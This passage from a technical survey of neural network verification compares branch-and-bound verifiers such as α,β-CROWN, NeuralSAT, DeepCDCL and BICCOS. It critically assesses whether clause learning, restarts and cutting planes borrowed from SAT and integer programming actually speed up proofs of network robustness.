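Parallel computation made the verifier two to nine times faster with optimised bounds, but brought no gain while the bounds were loose. BaBSR timed out on 35% to 54% of the problems in the last three columns. Each timeout counts as only one hour, so the improvement is probably larger than those columns show.

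On the easy problems, the new verifier explored more branches than BaBSR (2,589 on average, against 585), but it took only about 5 milliseconds per branch, while BaBSR took nearly a second. Some of the speedup doesn't depend on the hardware, since the new verifier was significantly faster than BaBSR even on a single processor core without a GPU.

### Splits that contradict each other

Bound propagation can miss contradictions that a linear program would find. Xu and colleagues give a small example with two neurons that receive the same input x between −1 and 1:

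f = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

The output is always 0, so f ≥ 0 holds. If the verifier makes the first neuron inactive and the second active, f becomes −x, and propagation gives a lower bound of −1. But the first split requires x ≤ 0 and the second requires x ≥ 0, so only x = 0 is possible. Propagation ignores these conditions, and no neuron is left to split, so the verifier can never finish the proof. Xu and colleagues prove that solving linear programs in such cases is enough to make the verifier complete.

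The verifier uses linear programs only when propagation gets stuck or when 12,000 subproblems are open. If a linear program closes a subproblem, the verifier also tries to close its parent, which would remove all the parent's other descendants. This is a little like backjumping in a SAT solver, but the verifier doesn't store a clause that could close branches elsewhere.

β-CROWN, which several of the same researchers introduced in 2021, includes the split conditions in the propagation. For each split it adds a multiple β of the condition to the function it is bounding. In the example, the first split requires x ≤ 0. For any β ≥ 0, βx is then never positive, so −x + βx is a valid lower bound on f. With β = 1 this is 0 for every x, which closes the case without a linear program. Gradient descent adjusts the β values together with the α values.

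The verifier α,β-CROWN combines both sets of parameters. It first looks for a counterexample with a fast attack and tries to prove the property with optimised α values. If neither settles the problem, it starts branch and bound with β-CROWN's bounds, usually choosing splits by BaBSR's scores or a form of Filtered Smart Branching. The cutting-plane methods GCP-CROWN and BICCOS add further constraints to tighten these bounds. α,β-CROWN has repeatedly won the field's yearly competition.

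### Why GPUs favour branch and bound

A GPU is fast when it applies the same operation to many numbers at once. Branch-and-bound subproblems suit a GPU because they share the network's weights and differ only in their bounds, slopes and split conditions. Xu and colleagues sent 200 to 400 subproblems through the network together.

De Palma and colleagues obtained a similar effect while keeping the full triangle. They cut the network between layers, give each piece its own copy of the shared variables, and penalise differences between the copies. The problem for each unstable neuron can then be solved by comparing the three corners of its triangle. Any choice of penalties gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop whenever the bound is good enough. One GPU can solve several hundred linear programs at once this way, and the complete verifier cut average times by a factor of up to 50 over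 earlier systems.

Clause learning is harder to run in batches on a GPU. In unit propagation, each forced value may depend on the one before, and the solver reads clauses scattered across memory. Two branches usually trigger different clauses, so a GPU cannot simply apply the same steps to both. The search is also sequential, because each conflict produces a clause that influences the next decision. If a solver explored 400 branches at once, a clause learned from one would come too late to help the other 399. SAT solvers can run in parallel, but usually as a modest number of separate searches that exchange clauses.

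A verifier could still learn clauses between batches. It could bound a few hundred subproblems on the GPU, derive clauses from those it verifies, and use the clauses to discard or simplify other subproblems before the next batch. But fast bounds make it harder for a clause to save more time than it takes to derive, because each subproblem it removes would have taken only milliseconds.

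## NeuralSAT and DeepCDCL: clause learning and restarts over ReLU phases

NeuralSAT, by Duong and colleagues, combines clause learning with bound propagation, even though a learned clause can save little time when bounds are fast to compute. It checks partial patterns of ReLU phases inside the search loop of a modern SAT solver, computing the bounds with the same software library as α,β-CROWN.

### The search loop

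NeuralSAT represents each neuron's phase by a Boolean variable vᵢ, with true for active. The initial clauses, (vᵢ ∨ ¬vᵢ), rule nothing out, so all useful clauses have to come from conflicts. The search then repeats the following steps:

1. Unit propagation sets every phase that the learned clauses force.
2. A linear program checks whether the phases fixed so far are compatible with the input constraints and the negated property. It simply leaves out the ReLU constraints of undecided neurons.
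3. If they are compatible, further linear programs narrow the range of each input, and bound propagation computes new limits for every neuron and output.
4. If the limits on the output rule out a violation of the property, the branch is closed. Otherwise, NeuralSAT fixes the phase of every undecided neuron whose input the limits show to be always positive or never positive.
5. If the branch is still open, NeuralSAT picks an undecided neuron by Filtered Smart Branching, gives it a random phase and opens a new decision level.
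6. If the branch is closed, NeuralSAT learns a clause and backjumps.

A conflict at level 0 means the property holds. If every neuron has a phase and the linear program still has a solution, the property fails.

The inference in step 4 is the theory propagation that Duong and colleagues found missing from Planet and Reluplex. Designers of SMT solvers usually advise against testing every undecided variable this way, because it takes too long. NeuralSAT has already computed the limits for another purpose, so the test adds only about 4% to the running time on average.

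NeuralSAT restarts when it has explored too many branches or spent too long on one attempt. It keeps the learned clauses but splits in a different order.

Two other features also affect NeuralSAT's results. It first runs two fast methods for finding counterexamples, and starts the search only if both fail. For problems with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, it splits the input ranges, so its results on those networks are probably weak evidence about how useful clauses over ReLU phases are.

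### A proof in four rounds

Duong and colleagues illustrate the search on a network with two hidden neurons:

x₃ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1), x₄ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), x₅ = −x₃ + x₄ − 1.

The input x₁ lies between −1 and 1, and x₂ between −2 and 2. The property is x₅ ≤ 0, so NeuralSAT looks for an input that makes x₅ > 0.

| Round | Phases fixed | Deduction | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | x₅ ≤ 1 | decide that x₄ is inactive |
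| 2 | x₄ inactive | x₅ ≤ −1 | conflict, learn the clause (v₄) |
| 3 | x₄ active | x₃ ≥ 0.5 and x₅ ≤ 0.5 | infer that x₃ is active |
| 4 | both active | no solution with x₅ > 0 | conflict at level 0, the property holds |

In round 1, x₃ is at least 0 and x₄ is at most 2, so x₅ is at most 0 + 2 − 1 = 1, and a counterexample is still possible. In round 2, the solver has decided that x₄ is inactive, so x₄ is 0 and x₅ = −x₃ − 1 is at most −1, which rules out a counterexample. Since that was the only decision so far, the learned clause requires x₄ to be active.

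In round 3, unit propagation makes x₄ active, which requires x₁ + x₂ > 1. Since x₁ is at most 1, x₂ must be positive. The input of x₃ is then at least −0.5 + 0 + 1 = 0.5, so x₃ is also active and NeuralSAT never has to split on it. In round 4 the network is linear, with x₅ = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3. Its maximum is −0.5, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2.

The example shows how the parts fit together, but clause learning contributes nothing to it. Any tree search would try the active phase of x₄ after the inactive one had failed. Better bounds would even have made the search unnecessary. The triangle for x₄ gives x₄ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 3)/3. For x₃ one can use the lower line with slope ⅔, which is

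x₃ ≥ ⅔(−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1).

Substituting both into x₅ gives x₅ ≤ ⅔x₁ − ⅔, which is never positive. Bound propagation with optimised slopes therefore proves the property without deciding any ReLU phases.

### When a clause can close another branch

The algorithm Duong and colleagues present has no step like Planet's elastic filtering, which looks for a small set of contradictory phases. The algorithm can replace inferred phases with the decisions behind them, as it did with x₃ in round 4, but when a contradiction comes from the arithmetic, the resulting clause probably lists all the decisions on the branch.

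Such a clause cannot close any other branch of the same search tree, because every other branch differs in at least one decision from the branch that produced the clause. It becomes useful after a restart, when NeuralSAT splits the neurons in a different order and the clause can force a phase early. So restarts may matter more in NeuralSAT than in a SAT solver, whose learned clauses are often much shorter than the list of decisions.

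### What the restart experiment isolates

Many of the problems in the yearly competition take only seconds, too little time for clause learning to have much effect. Duong and colleagues therefore built a harder benchmark, CIFAR_GDVB. They took a convolutional network for small colour photographs and generated 42 variants with different numbers of layers and neurons, along with 39 robustness properties. They removed the problems that α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB, another branch-and-bound verifier, could solve within 20 seconds. The property holds in all 60 remaining problems.

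NeuralSAT solved 58 of the 60 problems with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. Without restarts it solved 38, so restarts raised the total by 53%. They also reduced the median number of search steps by 11% and the median number of decisions by 9%, even though each restart repeats some earlier work.

In this experiment, Duong and colleagues removed only restarts and kept clause learning in both versions, so the results measure how much restarts add to a verifier that already learns clauses. The experiment cannot measure how much clause learning itself adds, although they present it as an ablation of both techniques.

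Learned clauses may have helped NeuralSAT solve the extra 20 problems by shortening the later attempts, as Duong and colleagues believe, or a new order of splits may simply have produced a smaller tree. Carla Gomes and others showed in 1998 that restarts can speed up randomised backtracking even when the solver carries nothing over. NeuralSAT could restart up to three times, each time after 300 branches or 50 seconds, so the fourth attempt had nearly the whole 30 minutes. If the first order was bad, a different one could have been enough to finish the proof.

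Duong and colleagues reply that restarting without learned clauses amounts to running the verifier again with a different random seed, and that the benefit would be limited. This is plausible, since when a property holds there is no counterexample to find by luck, and each attempt has to finish a complete proof. It would be easy to test by deleting NeuralSAT's learned clauses at each restart, or by keeping the restarts and turning clause learning off, but they report neither test.

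### Against verifiers that do not learn

The comparison with other verifiers covers four benchmarks from the 2022 competition and CIFAR_GDVB. MNISTFC consists of small fully connected networks for handwritten digits, and the networks in CIFAR2020 and RESNET have between 11,000 and 62,000 neurons. The rows for benchmarks count only proofs that a property holds, and the first column gives the number of such problems that at least one verifier has solved. (nnenum is a verifier that computes the set of possible outputs exactly or approximately, and the figures for Marabou are for its better version, from 2021.)

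| | Known to hold | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | MN-BaB | nnenum | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 139 | 139 | 137 | 105 | 139 | 138 |
| MNISTFC | 56 | 56 | 34 | 36 | 39 | 35 |
| CIFAR2020 | 149 | 148 | 144 | 145 | 50 | – |
| RESNET | 49 | 49 | 38 | 34 | – | – |
| CIFAR_GDVB | 60 | 60 | 58 | 47 | – | – |
| All proofs | 453 | 452 | 411 | 367 | 228 | 173 |
| Counterexamples | 136 | 133 | 136 | 116 | 78 | 66 |

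NeuralSAT came second overall, solving 547 problems to α,β-CROWN's 585. It found every known counterexample, though the attacks that run before the search may have found most of them. Neither α,β-CROWN nor MN-BaB learns clauses. Of the 60 hard problems, α,β-CROWN solved all and MN-BaB solved 47, a far larger gap than the one between α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT.

Duong and colleagues attribute the gap to engineering. NeuralSAT was an early prototype and they had tuned none of its parameters, whereas α,β-CROWN had been in development for over four years and its developers had tuned an average of ten parameters for each benchmark. This is a fair defence of NeuralSAT as a tool, but it also means that the comparison provides no evidence for clause learning, because the two programs' other differences could explain a gap in either direction.

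Duong and colleagues also compare NeuralSAT with Marabou, which doesn't learn clauses. Marabou did slightly better on the two benchmarks with small networks but couldn't handle the larger ones. They take this as a sign that clause learning helps more as networks grow, since harder problems leave more time for clauses to accumulate. But unlike Marabou, NeuralSAT also computes its bounds on a GPU for large networks, which could explain the difference just as well.

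### How much a 16-literal clause excludes

Another argument for clause learning is that the learned clauses are short relative to the size of the network. In the largest problem in the study, with 62,464 neurons, they had 16 literals on average. A clause of that length leaves 62,448 variables free, so it excludes 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ assignments. According to Duong and colleagues, the reduction therefore grows combinatorially with the size of the network.

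The number is enormous because there are 2⁶²⁴⁶⁴ assignments in total. The clause excludes one in 2¹⁶ of them, or one in 65,536. A clause with 16 literals excludes the same share in an ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons.

Branch and bound without learning also removes assignments at this rate. If it closes a branch after 16 decisions, it eliminates 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ assignments without a clause. A clause saves work only when it closes or shortens another branch, which depends on how many decisions it leaves out. If a contradiction appears after 30 decisions and only 16 of them matter, the clause covers every setting of the other 14 and could save the verifier up to 16,383 repetitions. If the branch had only those 16 decisions, the clause saves none in that tree. Judging the clauses therefore requires knowing the depth of the branches as well as the average clause length.

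Still, 16 literals is short for a learned clause on a network of this size. The clauses may be short simply because good bounds close branches after few decisions, which keeps the tree shallow.

### DeepCDCL: finding clauses in the background

In *DEEPCDCL*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) address the time it takes to find short clauses. Their verifier combines the SAT solver Z3 with Marabou and uses elastic filtering, as Planet does. The filtering often took too long, so they moved it out of the search.

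DeepCDCL runs solver threads and analyser threads in parallel. When a solver thread closes a branch, it adds the branch's phases to a shared pool and continues searching without waiting for a clause. An analyser thread takes the phases from the pool, looks for a small contradictory subset and puts the resulting clause into a second pool. Every solver thread collects the new clauses at the start of its next round, so a clause found in one part of the search can help in another.

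The analysers process only the most recent branch, which keeps them from falling behind. They first check whether all the phases of a branch together contradict the linear constraints. Sometimes the phases do not, presumably because Marabou closed the branch by a deduction that the linear program cannot reproduce. Ordinary elastic filtering would reveal this only after removing the slack from every constraint in turn.

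The drawbacks of this arrangement are that the solver has already continued searching by the time it receives the clause, and that the analyser threads take processor time that could have gone into the search. In the experiments, DeepCDCL used ten threads for each task.

Liu and colleagues compared DeepCDCL with Marabou on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with four properties each and a limit of 30 minutes per problem. DeepCDCL proved 47 more properties and found two more counterexamples. It was more than ten times as fast on 24 problems, and more than a hundred times as fast on 11 of those.

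The other test used seven fully connected networks for handwritten digits, with 470 problems left after a fast attack had removed the easy counterexamples. DeepCDCL was faster than Marabou on almost all the properties that hold, but usually only slightly. It proved only four more within the one-hour limit. It ran at least 25% faster on 75 problems, and 1,478 times as fast on one. It also found six fewer counterexamples, which Liu and colleagues attribute to how the solvers search. Marabou spreads its threads over a wider part of the search space, whereas DeepCDCL stays in a region without solutions until it has proved that there are none.

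Besides learning clauses, DeepCDCL differs from Marabou in dividing the input space a limited number of times, which Liu and colleagues found especially useful for networks with few inputs, and in simplifying the data that Marabou copies when it backtracks. The large gain on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, and the small gain on images, which have 784, are consistent with input division causing much of the improvement. Testing DeepCDCL with its analysers switched off would have shown whether it did.

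Their case study is more informative about the clauses themselves. The problem asks whether small changes can make a network with two layers of 256 neurons read a "1" as a "6". Marabou explored 179 states and closed 90 branches. DeepCDCL explored 17 states and closed five, and its tree is part of Marabou's, so the difference does not come from splitting on other neurons. The core of the proof involves three neurons, a, b and c:

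- If a is active, there is a contradiction, so a must be inactive.
- If a is inactive and b is active, there is a contradiction, so b must be inactive too.
- Once b is inactive, Marabou's bounds show that c cannot be active.
- If a and c are both inactive, there is a contradiction, so no case remains.

The conflict clauses here have only one or two literals, although the network has 512 hidden neurons. A solver can therefore learn very short clauses from a trained, fully connected network, and these can shrink the tree by a factor of ten. One chosen example doesn't show how common such clauses are, and the modest speed-ups on the other image problems suggest that most proofs benefit less.

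### Later versions of NeuralSAT

*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) adapts NeuralSAT's search to process many open branches at once. Its verifier, VeriStable, keeps these branches in a list and adds both phases to it after each decision, so the search no longer backtracks. VeriStable collects the clauses from all the branches that closed in one round and uses them in the next.

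VeriStable also adds neuron stabilisation, which tries to fix neurons' phases without splitting. It picks up to 64 undecided neurons whose bounds are close to 0 and tightens those bounds with a mixed-integer program that includes the phases fixed so far. This takes longer than bound propagation, but fixing a neuron near the top of the tree removes a split from every branch below it.

Duong and colleagues tested these additions on 51 hard problems with handwritten digits, MNIST_GDVB, with 15 minutes for each problem:

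| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| NeuralSAT of 2023 | 4 |
| with stabilisation | 6 |
| with parallel search | 14 |
| with parallel search and restarts | 17 |
| with parallel search and stabilisation | 38 |
| with all three | 48 |

Stabilisation and parallel search account for most of the improvement. Stabilisation comes from integer programming, and the gain from parallel search depends largely on hardware. Restarts increased the number of problems solved by three without stabilisation and by ten with it. All versions learned clauses, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of clause learning either.

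α,β-CROWN solved 40 of the same problems, so a verifier with clause learning solved more here. But the selection of problems favoured it, because Duong and colleagues had removed every problem that α,β-CROWN or MN-BaB could solve within 200 seconds, but not those that VeriStable could solve as quickly. They also chose α,β-CROWN's settings, using those for MNISTFC because the defaults did badly.

*NeuralSAT*, by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, describes the tool's 2025 version, which includes parallel search and stabilisation and handles many more types of network. This version adds two optimisations. For networks with many outputs, it checks several output constraints together, accepting looser bounds to use much less memory. For small, fully connected ReLU networks, it first gives the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver and starts its own search only if that fails.

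They tested it on the benchmarks of the 2024 competition, with 500 seconds per problem. The table gives the totals.

| Verifier | Properties proved | Counterexamples | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, tuned | 1,298 | 982 | 88.8% |
| NeuralSAT, 2025 version | 1,296 | 981 | 88.7% |
| NeuralSAT, 2024 version | 1,201 | 973 | 84.7% |
| α,β-CROWN, default settings | 892 | 954 | 71.9% |

This largely supports the earlier defence. NeuralSAT has almost caught up with α,β-CROWN without tuning for individual benchmarks, although it chooses some methods automatically based on the network's structure. The default settings are a weak baseline, since they solved none of the problems in one benchmark where every other version solved 98%. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that NeuralSAT again came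 second to α,β-CROWN.

Neither of the new optimisations comes from SAT solving. Of the 95 additional proofs since the 2024 version, 61 come from two image benchmarks with many outputs, where the old version ran short of memory. Another 33 come from a text-classification benchmark, where Duong and colleagues credit the mixed-integer solver. NeuralSAT never reaches its clause-learning step on problems that this solver settles.

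The 2025 version still learns clauses, but Duong and colleagues don't test it without clause learning. They say they are still exploring decision heuristics that, like VSIDS, favour neurons from recent conflict clauses.

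## GCP-CROWN and BICCOS: cutting planes and learned conflicts

NeuralSAT and DeepCDCL store the reason for a closed branch as a clause over ReLU phases. A clause has no effect until the search has fixed all but one of its phases. A verifier can also write the reason as a linear inequality and add it to the relaxed problem, where it may improve the bounds before the search has fixed any of those phases. Such an inequality, called a cutting plane or cut, removes part of the relaxation without removing any counterexamples.

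### A clause as an inequality

As in the mixed-integer encoding, let dᵢ be 1 if neuron i is active and 0 if it is inactive. Suppose that no counterexample has neuron 1 active and neuron 2 inactive. The clause for this is (¬d₁ ∨ d₂). If a true literal counts as 1 and a false one as 0, the clause requires (1 − d₁) + d₂ to be at least 1, which is the same as

d₁ − d₂ ≤ 0.

The only pattern this excludes is d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 0. The general form is in Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*. If a closed branch has the neurons in a set A active and those in a set I inactive, the cut is

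Σ dᵢ (over A) − Σ dᵢ (over I) ≤ |A| − 1,

where |A| is the number of neurons in A. The left side can reach |A| only if every neuron has the phase it had on the closed branch.

A small example shows what the inequality adds. Take two neurons with inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1,

r₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and r₂ = ReLU(−x₁),

and let the property be that y = r₁ + r₂ stays below 1.2. The true maximum of y is 1, but the triangle relaxation allows 1.5. At x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, it lets r₁ be ½ (with d₁ = ½) although the real neuron outputs 0.

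If both neurons are active, y = x₂ − 1, which is never positive, so this case contains no counterexample. The clause (¬d₁ ∨ ¬d₂) rules this case out, but a SAT solver can't use it until it has made one of the neurons active. The cut d₁ + d₂ ≤ 1 proves the property without splitting, because the encoding already contains r₁ ≤ d₁ and r₂ ≤ d₂, so y ≤ d₁ + d₂ ≤ 1. The cut also does everything the clause does, since setting either variable to 1 forces the other to 0.

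A cut may exclude inputs the network can receive, as long as the property holds for them. This can distort the minimum or maximum the verifier computes, but it cannot exclude a counterexample.

Long clauses make weak cuts because the inequality only requires the values of the literals to add up to at least 1. If every phase variable is ½, any two literals are enough to satisfy it. NeuralSAT's clauses averaged 16 literals on its largest network. A 16-literal cut has no effect unless the relaxed values of its literals average less than 1/16.

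### Conflict analysis in integer programming

Integer-programming solvers adopted conflict analysis from SAT solvers long before verifiers did. In *Conflict analysis in mixed integer programming* (2007, first released as a report in 2005), Tobias Achterberg noted that these solvers usually discarded infeasible subproblems and the information in them. He generalised the SAT method so that a solver could derive valid inequalities from those subproblems. Mexi and colleagues report in *Cut-based Conflict Analysis in Mixed Integer Programming* (2024) that two other groups independently proposed their own versions.

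According to its documentation, the open-source solver SCIP stores a conflict as a linear inequality if it involves only 0/1 variables, and otherwise as a list of alternative bounds, at least one of which must hold. ReLU phases are 0/1 variables, so the linear inequality is always available in verification.

Mexi and colleagues go further and do the conflict analysis itself on inequalities, by combining and rounding them. On a varied set of standard problems, this made SCIP faster, produced smaller search trees and solved more problems.

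### GCP-CROWN: cuts in bound propagation

Bound propagation replaces each unstable neuron with two straight lines, which removes the phase variables that most useful cuts contain. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* introduced GCP-CROWN, which restores these variables. Its cuts can be any linear inequalities over the inputs, the phase variables and the values of neurons in any layer, before or after the ReLU.

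GCP-CROWN treats a cut much as β-CROWN treats a split. It multiplies the cut by a number β ≥ 0 and adds the result to the function it is bounding. In the example, this gives

r₁ + r₂ + β(1 − d₁ − d₂).

The last term is never negative when the cut holds, so any upper limit on the sum is also an upper limit on y. With β = 0 the limit is 1.5, as before. It falls to 1.25 with β = ½ and to 1 with β = 1, but rises to 2 with β = 2. Every choice of β is valid, and gradient descent searches for the best one while adjusting the slopes α. A closed-form formula eliminates each phase variable, so the calculation still runs layer by layer on a GPU. This shortcut can make the limit slightly looser than the one from an exact linear program with the same cuts.

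The cuts come from CPLEX, a commercial mixed-integer solver. Gurobi is usually faster on these problems but can't export its cuts. CPLEX runs on the CPU while the GPU runs branch and bound, and in each round the verifier collects whatever new cuts are ready. CPLEX derives the cuts for the whole problem, before any branching, so they are valid in every branch. The verifier works on the easiest subproblems first and leaves the hard ones until it has more cuts.

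GCP-CROWN gets its cuts from CPLEX with branching switched off. CPLEX finds them by combining and rounding the inequalities that describe the network, as in the short proof for the pigeonhole formula. Since there are no closed branches to learn from, any gain from these cuts comes from integer programming, not conflict analysis.

### Results with and without MIP cuts

Without cuts, GCP-CROWN reduces to β-CROWN, and the two share their code, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of the cuts, although the new order of subproblems may also contribute a little. The first test used the base, wide and deep CIFAR10 networks, with 100 properties each and a one-hour time limit. The middle column gives the results for Gurobi solving the whole problem with tight bounds from bound propagation.

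| Network | β-CROWN, no cuts | Gurobi | GCP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: average time | 118 s | 336 s | 4.1 s |
| average branches | 208,018 | 8,523 | 2,581 |
| timeouts | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Wide: average time | 78 s | 204 s | 3.0 s |
| average branches | 116,913 | 2,030 | 2,095 |
| timeouts | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Deep: average time | 5.7 s | 77 s | 3.9 s |
| average branches | 41 | 1,364 | 111 |
| timeouts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

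Each timeout counts as an hour, so three timeouts account for 108 seconds of β-CROWN's 118-second average on the base network. β-CROWN averaged only about 10 seconds on the other 97 properties. The cuts helped mainly on the five properties where β-CROWN timed out, and they helped little on the deep network.

On oval21, a harder set of 30 properties from the 2021 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 11 and Gurobi with tight limits proved 15. GCP-CROWN proved 22 or 23 (the paper gives both numbers), and at most 27 could hold. On 72 properties of residual networks, cuts raised the number proved from 58 to 63, while Gurobi proved 46. So the cuts worked better in a fast GPU search than in a solver like Gurobi, which normally uses them.

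The same paper examines the cuts for the 39 hardest queries in oval21. GCP-CROWN used an average of 1,683 cuts per query. Before any branching, the cuts raised the average lower bound from −2.54 by 0.51, about a fifth of the way to zero. That was enough to prove four of the queries immediately. The others still needed a search, but every subproblem benefited from the cuts. Nearly all the cuts combined variables from several layers, and every one included at least one phase variable.

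cplex stops helping on large networks. Zhou and colleagues tested it on classifiers for CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet, two sets of small colour photographs with many classes, where the networks have 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters (an appendix puts the smallest at 5.4 million). cplex could not solve even the first linear program in 200 seconds and produced no cuts. It still produced about 270 cuts per hard problem on a CIFAR10 network whose layer sizes add up to about 2.1 million parameters. With a time limit of a few minutes, the boundary probably lies at several million parameters.

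Earlier verifiers used more restricted cuts. MN-BaB, introduced in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022), adds inequalities that link several neurons in one layer. It computes them directly from the layer, so it learns nothing from closed branches either. On two residual networks, these inequalities reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of a hundred to a thousand. Yet with the same rule for choosing splits (BaBSR), the number of images verified rose only from 42 to 47 out of 100 on one network and from 61 to 63 on the other. Each bound took longer to compute, and many of the remaining images were probably still much too hard to verify.

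### BICCOS: cuts from closed branches

BICCOS (branch-and-bound inferred cuts with constraint strengthening), by Zhou and colleagues, obtains its cuts from the search and does not need a mixed-integer solver. Whenever bound propagation closes a branch, BICCOS can turn the phases on that branch into a cut.

In this raw form the cut is useless for the rest of the tree, for the same reason that NeuralSAT's clauses may be. Suppose the search in the earlier example splits first on some unrelated neuron 3, then on neurons 2 and 1, and closes the branch where all three are active. The cut is

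d₁ + d₂ + d₃ ≤ 2.

In the other half of the tree, d₃ is 0, so the inequality holds whatever d₁ and d₂ are. Every other branch satisfies the cut in the same way.

BICCOS therefore tries to drop neurons that the proof did not need. If it drops neuron 3, the cut becomes d₁ + d₂ ≤ 1. In the half where neuron 3 is inactive, this limits y to 1, so the verifier closes that half without splitting on neurons 1 and 2 again.

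To choose which neurons to drop, BICCOS uses numbers that the search has already produced:

1. It gives each split on the branch a score, the amount by which the lower bound rose when the search added that split.
2. It keeps every split with a positive multiplier in the final bound, because the bound relies on it directly.
3. Among the other splits, it drops those with the lowest scores.
4. It computes the bound again without the dropped splits. If the branch still closes, the shorter list of phases gives a new cut.

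The last step is necessary because a split can matter even if its multiplier is zero. Removing the split makes the neuron unstable again and restores its triangle relaxation, which may loosen the bound. BICCOS can repeat the procedure to shorten a cut further. In the experiments, however, it made only one attempt per branch, with a drop threshold of 50%, and only during the first 40 rounds of the search.

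Planet and DeepCDCL use elastic filtering for the same purpose, which may take several linear programs for each conflict. BICCOS needs one more round of bound propagation, which the GPU can do quickly. It also merges cuts where possible. For example, adding d₁ + d₂ ≤ 1 and d₁ − d₂ ≤ 0 gives 2d₁ ≤ 1, and since d₁ is 0 or 1, it must be 0. Written as clauses, the two cuts are (¬d₁ ∨ ¬d₂) and (¬d₁ ∨ d₂), and resolution gives ¬d₁.

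BICCOS makes two further changes to produce short cuts early. It explores the tree level by level, because branches near the root have fixed few phases. It can also begin with a multi-tree search, which grows several shallow trees with different splits. A cut from one tree is valid in all of them and may close branches in the others even without strengthening. After five rounds, BICCOS continues with only the tree it has expanded most often, but keeps the cuts from all of them. The multi-tree search serves much the same purpose as NeuralSAT's restarts.

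The original GCP-CROWN could not use these cuts because it did not handle phase variables that the search had already fixed. The extended version handles these variables and uses one list of cuts for all subproblems, so the GPU can still process the subproblems in batches.

### What the ablation shows

Zhou and colleagues ran five versions with the same hardware and the same rule for choosing splits. The table gives the percentage of properties each version proved. The first seven rows cover MNIST and CIFAR10 networks, most of them trained to resist attacks, with 200 images per network and a limit of 200 seconds per image. The automatic version may add multi-tree search, cuts from CPLEX, or both, depending on the size of the problem.

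| Network or benchmark | No cuts (β-CROWN) | MIP cuts | Learned cuts | Learned cuts, multi-tree | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 70.5 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR10, CNN-A-Adv | 45.5 | 48.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR10, CNN-A-Adv-4 | 46.5 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 47.5 | 48.5 |
| CIFAR10, CNN-A-Mix | 42.5 | 47.5 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 48.5 |
| CIFAR10, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 51.0 | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.0 | 56.0 |
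| CIFAR10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5 | 49.0 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR10, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 56.0 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| oval22 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 86.7 |
| CIFAR100 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 62.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

Learned cuts improved on β-CROWN in every row. On the MNIST network, they raised the share of images verified to 76.5%, the highest possible, because an attack finds counterexamples for the rest.

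The table does not support Zhou and colleagues' claim that multi-tree search significantly improves the results. The 54.5% they cite on CNN-B-Adv is the automatic version's result. Adding multi-tree search alone raised the figure from 52.0% to 52.5%, and BICCOS verified one fewer image in total across the seven networks. The cuts that BICCOS finds during the main search seem to be sufficient.

The number of branches usually fell as well. On the CIFAR10 version of CNN-A-Adv, the average went from 63,810 without cuts to 28,559 with 353 MIP cuts and 18,614 with 169 learned cuts. Each average covers only the problems that version solved, so solving more hard problems can raise it. That may be why the average for CNN-A-Mix-4 rose from 1,566 to 26,609 with learned cuts. On TinyImageNet, the average number of branches barely changed (907 and 903) but the average time halved, so some of the gain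 there may have a cause other than fewer branches.

In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues passed their cuts to an ordinary mixed-integer solver to take the GPU out of the comparison. With these cuts, the solver was faster on all four benchmarks than Venus2, a verifier whose cuts come from analysing which phases imply others. The learned cuts are therefore also useful outside GCP-CROWN.

The cuts take time to produce. Strengthening adds 3 to 20 seconds in total on hard problems, and multi-tree search adds 2 to 10 seconds, which can slow down easy problems. If the time limit is short, the search may end before the cuts save as much time as they took to produce. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that the method relies on ReLU's two linear pieces and that the gain varies from network to network.

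### Learning or relaxation?

On the seven smaller networks, with 1,400 images in total, MIP cuts verified 33 more images than β-CROWN, learned cuts 52 more, and the automatic version 68 more. The two kinds of cut verify some of the same images, but each also verifies some that the other doesn't. On oval22, MIP cuts proved five more of the 30 properties, learned cuts two more, and the automatic version six more. On CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet, learned cuts proved six and five more out of 200, while MIP cuts from cplex added none.

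This comparison is better evidence that learning from closed branches helps than NeuralSAT's restart experiment is, because the programs with and without learning are otherwise nearly the same. The gains are modest, usually between two and five percentage points.

These results do not show that clauses alone would help. BICCOS borrows from SAT solving when it records why a branch closed and removes the choices that did not matter. It then uses the result to tighten a relaxation, as integer programming does. The ablation adds both techniques at once. A test could separate their effects by storing the same strengthened conflicts as clauses, using them only to fix phases and close branches, and comparing the results. Zhou and colleagues report neither this test nor one with unstrengthened cuts.

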